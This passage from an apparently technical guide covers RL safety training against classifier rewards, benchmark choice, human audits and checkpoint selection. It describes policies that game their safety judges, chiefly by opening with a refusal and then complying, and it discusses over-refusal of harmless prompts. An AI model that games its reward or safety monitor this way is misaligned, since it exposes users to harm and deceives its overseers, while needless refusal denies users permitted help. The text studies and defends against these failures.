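| Probability and helpfulness | 1.25% → 0.47% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 1.7%, 3.3% |
| 0/1 verdict | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Delegation | 1.58% → 2.59% | 1.65% → 2.27% | 2.3%, 9.7% |
| LLM verdict | 1.67% → 2.71% | 2.17% → 2.60% | 6.0%, 7.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 4.0%, 6.3% |

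Only the 0/1 verdict led to a significant rise by this measure, in both runs. Attack success on HarmBench still fell well below its starting value, so the rise would have been missed with HarmBench alone. The judge was the same as in the first row, so the difference came from the form of the score. With a 0/1 reward, 92% of the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability. Lee and colleagues also point out that rewards within the remaining groups were much further apart, but dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation reduced the effect of this.

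In the earlier calculations, a 0/1 verdict with a well-placed threshold kept more helpful answers than a probability did. Those calculations were for the ideal policy, but a real run also has to learn from its samples, which gives the probability an advantage. In a later breakdown by subject, the increase under the 0/1 verdict was significant only for medical prompts (5.2 percentage points) and mental-health prompts (6.7 points). The gpt-oss results show no significant change on those prompts, so this detail needs confirmation.

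With WildGuard as the reward, the two reference judges disagreed. Passed harm stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard but rose in both runs according to gpt-oss, significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses unsafe, so an evaluation with a single reference judge could easily have missed the problem. No person checked these responses, but a separate test, StrongREJECT, also gave both WildGuard policies worse safety scores than the untrained model.

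The policies exploited Jev much less than Wang's policies exploited their judges. One likely reason is that a safety policy can always score well without exploiting errors by refusing, since a refusal is harmless. A small model that can't solve a mathematics problem has no such option, so its best route to a reward is a convincing wrong answer. If that is right, penalising refusals of harmful prompts, as the Qwen Team's hybrid reward does, increases the incentive to exploit the classifier's errors. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded helpfulness only on prompts that weren't harmful.

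### Shared blind spots and the human audit

Before training, Lee and colleagues compared Jev with human labels on a public test set. Of 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently passed 30, and it raised no confident false alarms. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed about as many when the researchers set aside the same proportion of uncertain cases for each judge. Of the 30 responses that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the judges' errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would have shared only about three misses. A second guard therefore adds much less protection than one would expect from its error rate alone.

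Sending low-confidence cases to a stronger judge doesn't catch harmful responses that the first judge, Jev, confidently labels safe, because those responses are never sent on. Raising the confidence threshold from 93% to 99% reduced these misses from 11% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then had to go to the second judge. Updating Jev didn't solve the problem either, since the new version missed 29 responses and the old one missed 30.

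Two people then labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs. In 60 cases, Jev had confidently passed a response that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only 13.3% of these 60 responses (95% interval 5% to 23%). Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

The human labels are not very reliable either. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, one of them decided the final label. If one harmful label had been enough, the figure would have been 33.3% instead of 13.3%. The annotators never agreed that a confident miss was harmful. The disputed cases seem to be borderline text rather than plainly dangerous instructions.

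Across the whole audit, ten confidently passed responses had a final label of harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and the stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught only the same one. Because the labels are so uncertain, it isn't clear how many of the other nine were the models' mistakes. The audit also covered only the last 50 steps, so it gives some evidence of the level of passed harm at the end but can't confirm that the amount fell.

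### The gain from a helpfulness term

The basic reward made the policies safer but worse at ordinary tasks, even though it penalised refusals on harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained Llama's answers to the untrained model's only 23% and 34% of the time in the two main runs. Average answer length fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. A short answer earned the full reward as long as it wasn't a refusal, so the policy had no incentive to give a complete one.

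For the helpfulness term, Jev rated each answer to a harmless prompt from 0 to 4. The reward was a quarter of the expected rating minus the probability of a refusal. Llama's win rate rose to 59% and 53%, and attack success on HarmBench fell to 1.7% and 3.3%, lower than without the term. Answers averaged just over 300 tokens, still shorter than the untrained model's, so a preference for length alone can't explain the judge's choices. The Qwen policy's win rates also improved, from 17% and 20% to 44% and 47%, but it stayed below the untrained model. In several runs, the policies still refused too many harmless prompts that looked risky.

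The study used only GRPO, on models with seven or eight billion parameters, and mostly ran each condition twice. Its results support using a probability and a helpfulness term with PPO, but PPO may not produce the same fall in harmful responses that pass the classifier.

### Signs of exploitation in the text

Some kinds of exploitation are easy to recognise in samples, as long as someone reads whole responses.

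| Pattern | Sign in the samples | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal followed by compliance | The text after the opening answers the harmful request | More responses open with a refusal, but average length doesn't fall |
| Stock template | Unrelated prompts draw the same sentences | Entropy drops sharply while the score rises |
| Very short answers | Replies to harmless questions leave out what the user needs | Average length falls while the score rises |
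| Plausible harm in ordinary prose | No visible sign without knowledge of the subject | The score rises while a second judge's rating stays flat or falls |

Guards can learn to pass responses that refuse and then comply. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A guard can therefore do well in training by treating the wording of a refusal as proof of safety, whatever else the response contains. Of the nine guards they tested, WildGuard relied on this shortcut most. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also used it, which may be why Qwen3Guard missed so many of the responses that gpt-oss flagged in the WildGuard runs. Smaller versions of a guard were generally more susceptible than larger ones.

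Two guards trained on data from the Aegis2 project were much less affected. That data includes safe responses that explain a danger or steer the conversation elsewhere, so "safe" and "refusal" are less closely tied. For guards that already have the shortcut, Feng and colleagues suppressed a small set of internal components without retraining, which removed about 79% of the errors caused by opening refusals and barely changed normal accuracy. A developer can check for the problem during a run by scoring responses with and without the opening refusal. If the safety score drops sharply without it, someone should read the response.

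Templated refusals are easier to count, and Yao and colleagues do so by tracking the share of responses that have at most 20 tokens and contain a refusal phrase. This measure is most informative on harmless prompts, where it should stay near zero. In their stress test, which rewarded one exact refusal sentence, RLOO worsened the answers to 80% of harmless prompts in the smallest model and 86% in a model four times as large, so using a larger policy does not protect against a reward that favours a template.

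The choice of training prompts can cause the same collapse. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a defence policy that trained only on adversarial prompts and learned to put a refusal in front of everything. The policy made Llama-3.1-70B refuse a children's arithmetic problem about an ice cream truck, which the model could otherwise solve.

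Falling length is a weaker signal, because a good refusal is shorter than a set of dangerous instructions. It helps to track length separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

### Why the opening changes most

Refusal openings and templates both concern the first few words of a response. Safety training changes those words most and often leaves the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. Researchers call this weakness shallow alignment, and several recent analyses explain why it occurs.

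Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers the case in which a whole response gets a single harm score $H$, as it does here. Let $h_t$ be the harm expected after the first $t$ tokens, averaged over all the ways the policy might continue. With $c_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$, the gradient of the average harm is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{c_t}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\big)\Big]$$

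Each position contributes only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm. Once the outcome is settled, $h_t$ is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to open with a refusal or with agreement. After a refusal the response is harmful 2% of the time, and after agreement 98% of the time. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 before the opening, which accounts for 0.23 of it, or 92%. The later tokens account for the remaining 8%. Young shows that, for weak safety training, the variance each position explains limits the KL divergence there, so the trained model should stay close to the reference model after the opening.

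With a good value model, PPO's advantages follow the same pattern, because the predicted score changes most at the opening. A poor value model can instead shift the credit in a long response toward the end.

The score in Young's formula comes from the classifier, which may be wrong about when a response's safety is settled. If a classifier scores every response that opens with a refusal as safe, nothing after the opening changes the score. The policy learns to begin with a refusal but gets no signal about what to write next, so it may continue as the reference model would. This would produce the responses that gpt-oss flagged in the WildGuard runs, although no experiment has yet traced them to this cause.

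Another explanation is that later tokens have small gradients because the model already predicts them with high probability. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured the probability that two Llama models assigned to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, because the start of a response makes the rest easier to predict. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is 0.5 if the token's probability is 50%, but only 0.01 if it is 99%. Lyu and colleagues analyse supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but PPO's update contains the same gradient, so the argument should largely apply to PPO too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction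 and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

Young's remedy is to add a penalty at every position. Training starts from partly written harmful responses and penalises the policy unless its next token begins to turn back towards safety. Young shows by calculation, not experiment, that beyond the point where the harm score is settled, the best policy under this penalty raises the log odds of turning back by the penalty's weight. With a weight of 3, a model that would otherwise turn back 1% of the time would do so 17% of the time.

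A simpler change that may also help with a frozen classifier is to use the lower of two scores as the reward, one for the full response and one for the response without its opening refusal. The policy then can't raise its reward by opening with a refusal and complying anyway. This roughly doubles the compute needed to score the affected responses, and a developer should first check that the classifier doesn't flag the second half of genuine refusals, which often restates the request.

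## Deciding whether to keep a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy's weights saved at one point in training. PPO's logs show how well a checkpoint scores on the reward, but the reward includes the classifier's errors, so deciding whether to keep a checkpoint requires other evidence.

### The order of the checks

A developer should write down the pass marks before running any test, when there is no favourite checkpoint to protect. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) argues that benchmarks used for release decisions must also state which hazards and attacks they leave out. The checks then run in this order:

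1. Sample responses to harmful prompts that training never used, and score them with at least two judges that had no part in the reward, as the Qwen Team did.
2. Count refusals on harmless prompts that look alarming.
3. Compare helpfulness and general ability with the starting model's.
4. Have people label a sample of the responses.
5. Compare several checkpoints and random seeds, not only the last checkpoint of one run.

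The first three checks are cheap enough to run on every saved checkpoint, while hand labelling can wait for the best two or three.

Comparing checkpoints requires using the same prompts, sampling settings and number of responses per prompt for each one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 50 answers to each of 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, whereas an earlier study that took one answer per prompt had reported 31% for the same model and prompts.

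### Harm: HarmBench and StrongREJECT

HarmBench pairs harmful requests with its own classifier, fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, which labels whether a response carries out the requested behaviour. The label is binary, so a vague answer and complete instructions can receive the same one.

StrongREJECT grades how useful a response would be to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote or collected 313 prompts in six categories. A language model decides whether the response refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

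$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A response that doesn't refuse and is rated 0.5 and 0.75 scores the average, 0.625. The score depends on ability as well as willingness, so a fall after PPO can mean that the policy has become vaguer rather than more careful. The refusal rate and the ability tests help distinguish the two. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a good result is weak evidence about how the policy handles requests for rarer, expert knowledge.

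HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's both agree fairly well with people. On 1,361 responses rated from 0 to 1, HarmBench's differed from the median human rating by 0.09 on average and StrongREJECT's by 0.08, compared with 0.58 for a simple search for refusal phrases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested both on 400 other responses and found 88.3% agreement for HarmBench and 89.5% for StrongREJECT.

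The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined the prompts and judges of five benchmarks, including StrongREJECT but not HarmBench, and tested every combination on 13 models. Swapping the judge changed a model's unsafe rate by a median standard deviation of 0.155, compared with 0.099 for swapping the prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the judge mattered more for just eight of the 13 models. But one judge flagged 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts, while another flagged about 12% of the same responses. Rankings were least stable for models fine-tuned for a specialist field, and one finance model moved across nine rank positions. Checkpoints from a single run may be just as hard to rank, because they differ less than separate models do.

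A judge can also make different errors on the starting model and the trained one. If $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful responses, the measured share $m$ is on average

$$m = \text{recall}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{recall}-\text{FPR}}$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are each harmful half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured harm rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly misses on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

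When a policy is fairly safe, the estimate of how often it gives unsafe responses depends most on the judge's false-positive rate. If a judge with 90% recall flags 6% of responses, the true rate of unsafe responses is about 1.2% if the judge's false-positive rate is 5%, but about 4.5% if it is 2%. The developer therefore has to measure the judge's errors on labelled responses from the checkpoint itself.

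A benchmark's definition of harm may also differ from the developer's. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares HarmBench's labels with verdicts under a written policy. The disagreements included borderline cybersecurity and weapons requests, and responses that opened with a refusal and then helped. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that total counts don't show which responses the judges agree on, so it is worth storing every judge's verdict on every response.

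### Over-refusal: XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest*, which contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They graded responses by hand because refusals take many forms, and separated full refusals from partial ones, which combine refusing with answering. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 22%. An automatic judge also has to classify partial refusals, so its rule for doing so should be explicit.

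XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even an inaccurate one, so a policy can pass with useless answers. Its questions are single English sentences, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that they may be getting too easy for the best models.

OR-Bench has a larger and harder set of 1,319 prompts labelled safe, but many of them may be harmful. For *DDOR* (2026), three experts relabelled 150 of these prompts and 150 from OR-Bench's toxic set. The published error rates imply that 56 of the 150 prompts from the safe set, or 37%, were harmful. One is a request for ways to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. If the 37% figure holds for the full set, a policy that refused every harmful prompt and no safe one would appear to over-refuse 37% of the time. *DDOR* presents a competing way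 to build such tests, so an independent check of the experts' labels would be useful. Until there is one, developers should relabel the prompts before using them.

The toxic set has 600 prompts and catches the opposite failure, a model that answers everything. Harm and over-refusal results are best read together. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores.

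### Tests with images

For a vision-language model, MM-SafetyBench supplies harmful questions with images, and in some of them the harmful words appear only in the image. Pairing XSTest's safe questions with unrelated photos, as Bachu and colleagues did, shows whether adding a picture is enough to cause refusals. Matched pairs like the bridge and the pond put the same question beside a safe picture and a dangerous one, which neither of the other tests does. The dangerous picture tests for harm, and the safe one tests for over-refusal.

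The judge must be given the image as well as the response, or it will miss the same harms that a text-only reward misses. A judge that receives the image can still flag a harmless response just because the picture is alarming. Scoring the same polite refusal with every test image reveals this error, because the refusal should always pass.

### Helpfulness and general ability

The starting model and the checkpoint should answer the same ordinary requests and the same ability tests, so the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, including 60 that only the starting model gets right and 40 that only the checkpoint gets right. The net loss is 20 questions, or two percentage points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{60+40} = 10$ questions. The loss is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the evidence is borderline.

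Published comparisons often omit uncertainty estimates and statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which 16% used either one to compare results.

### How many responses to audit

Finding no harmful responses in a random sample of 200 doesn't prove that the policy is safe. If a share $p$ of all responses is harmful, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives

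$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

If a sample of 200 responses contains no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. For a clean sample, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean responses. One harmful response among 200 raises the limit to about 2.4%. If labellers recognise only 80% of harmful responses, the limit for a clean sample of 200 is 1.9%.

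These limits apply only to the kind of prompt in the sample, and only if the responses are independent. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so ten responses to each of 20 prompts provide much less information than one response to each of 200.

### Sampling where the judges disagree

Labelling goes further if people read more of the responses on which the judges disagree. The raw share of harmful responses then means nothing, because the sample no longer resembles the policy's output. Suppose two judges score 10,000 responses, and people label 400 of them:

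| Judges' verdicts | All responses | Labelled | Found harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 9,300 | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| They disagree | 500 | 150 | 45 (30%) |
| Both flag | 200 | 50 | 40 (80%) |

The raw share is 87 out of 400, or 22%. To estimate the true rate, the developer weights each group by its share of all responses:

$$0.93 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 30\% + 0.02 \times 80\% \approx 4.0\%$$

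The standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 for a simple random sample of 400. About 90% of the remaining variance comes from the responses that both judges passed, because each harmful response found there represents 46.5 others. Skipping that group would save the most labelling but would leave out the harm that both judges miss.

The audit of a refusal detector in *DDOR* shows why reweighting matters. Experts read 200 responses that the detector had labelled as refusals and 200 that it had not. They found six false alarms and no missed refusals, for an F1 of 98.5. But if the detector labelled only 5% of a policy's responses as refusals, up to 1.5% of the other 95% could still be missed refusals. At that upper limit, the detector would find only about 77% of all refusals.

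### When automatic scores and human ratings part

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind gave the classic warning against trusting automatic scores after safety training in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), before most PPO work on safety. They made a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic by filtering its training data, filtering its output and steering it with PPLM. Together, the three methods cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt would be toxic from 44% to 1%, as measured by Perspective API.

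Human ratings improved too, so the methods worked. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings was 0.49 for the original model and 0.17 after filtering both data and output. Among the highest-scoring continuations of toxic prompts, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.13 after data filtering alone.

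The decline wasn't uniform, since adding PPLM to the two filters brought the overall correlation back to 0.49. The high-scoring groups were also small, and some of the decline is the base-rate effect described earlier. Bias was a further problem, as the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's texts scoring above 0.5 and in 30.2% of such texts after the strictest data filtering. Lowering Perspective's score further at that point could have removed a good deal of harmless text about gay people.

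Welbl and colleagues found these false alarms by oversampling high-scoring text for human rating and then weighting the ratings to compensate. A random sample would have contained very little high-scoring text.

### Comparing checkpoints and seeds

Choosing the best of many checkpoints makes the winner look better than it is. If ten checkpoints all had a true harm rate of 3%, and each answered its own random set of 300 prompts, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 1.5%. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

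Training with different seeds shows how much a result depends on luck. In the Jev study, one run ended with almost four times the HarmBench attack success rate of another run of the same recipe. A developer can still keep the better checkpoint if it passes the fresh test, but passing doesn't show that the recipe will work again.

### Repairs after a failed check

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the easiest fix. It suits a policy that got worse late in training, as policies did in Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments with preference rewards. If the policy began refusing too much as soon as it became safer, no earlier checkpoint will be good enough.

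Raising $\beta$ had much the same effect as stopping early in those experiments, but it requires a new run. It is most promising when tiny differences in score cause refusals. In the earlier three-response example, doubling $\beta$ restored many helpful answers and added hardly any harm. Raising $\beta$ does little about harmful responses that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

The best-supported remedy for over-refusal is to change the reward's terms. In the Qwen Team's experiment, including helpfulness and refusal terms in the reward removed nearly all the refusals but lowered the safety rate.

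If the audit finds harmful responses that the classifier missed, the direct repair is to label the policy's own responses and retrain the classifier on them. Dai and colleagues' policy became far less harmful over rounds in which they retrained their scoring models, but they also added new prompts, so the evidence for this repair is encouraging but indirect. To reduce labelling errors, the Qwen Team split its data in half and used models trained on one half to correct the labels on the other, so that no model checked labels it had learned from. The retrained classifier has to pass again every test that the original passed before PPO training, and the final test can't include responses used to retrain it.

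Combining several classifiers works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful responses, and a response passes only if all three pass it. With independent errors, 0.1% of harmful responses would get through. But if all three share six of every ten misses, at least 6% get through, and PPO can still reinforce them. Combining classifiers also increases false alarms. If each one independently flags 5% of harmless responses, together they flag 14%.

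In *DDOR*, GPT-4o mini alone let through 9.1% of harmful prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.5%, while a rule combining their scores let through 0.5%, or one prompt in 198. That is a good result for two judges from different companies, but the prompts were fixed and no policy had trained against the judges. In the Jev study, guards shared far more misses than they would have if their errors were independent. Judges may also agree only because their scoring methods are similar. Desai and colleagues found that using a language model as judge was a better predictor of similar rankings on two benchmarks than testing the same concept was. Before combining classifiers, a developer should count how many labelled harmful responses they all miss.

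Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the reward where an ensemble of value estimates, or a set of simulated human raters, disagrees. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in experiments on grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, but an error shared by all the estimates or raters produces no disagreement.

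### Choosing between two checkpoints

Suppose two checkpoints match the starting model on general ability, and people have labelled each checkpoint's responses to 500 harmful prompts and 250 alarming but harmless ones.

| Result | Starting model | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to harmful prompts | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 4% | 20% | 8% |

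A has half B's harm rate, but the choice between them depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs in use. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and 4,000 are harmless but alarming. A would then give 20 harmful responses and 800 needless refusals, and B would give 40 and 320. Choosing A would prevent 20 harmful responses but add 480 needless refusals, or 24 for each harmful response prevented.

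A is therefore the better choice only if one harmful response is worse than 24 needless refusals. Most developers would probably pick B if the harmful responses were mild insults, but they should pick A if the responses were instructions that could get someone killed. The break-even point also depends on the traffic, and would rise to 240 refusals if only 100 requests in 100,000 were harmful.

The gap in refusals is 12 points with a standard error of about 3, so it is almost certainly real. The gap in harm is 2 points with a standard error of 1.1, so chance could explain it. Labelling another 1,500 responses from each checkpoint would halve the standard error of the harm gap.

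An average also doesn't show how severe the harmful responses are. If checkpoint B's 20 harmful responses include two sets of usable weapon instructions and checkpoint A's 10 are all insults, B should fail whatever the ratio. If A's refusals also exceed the limit the developer set in advance, the developer should keep neither checkpoint and change the reward's terms before the next run.
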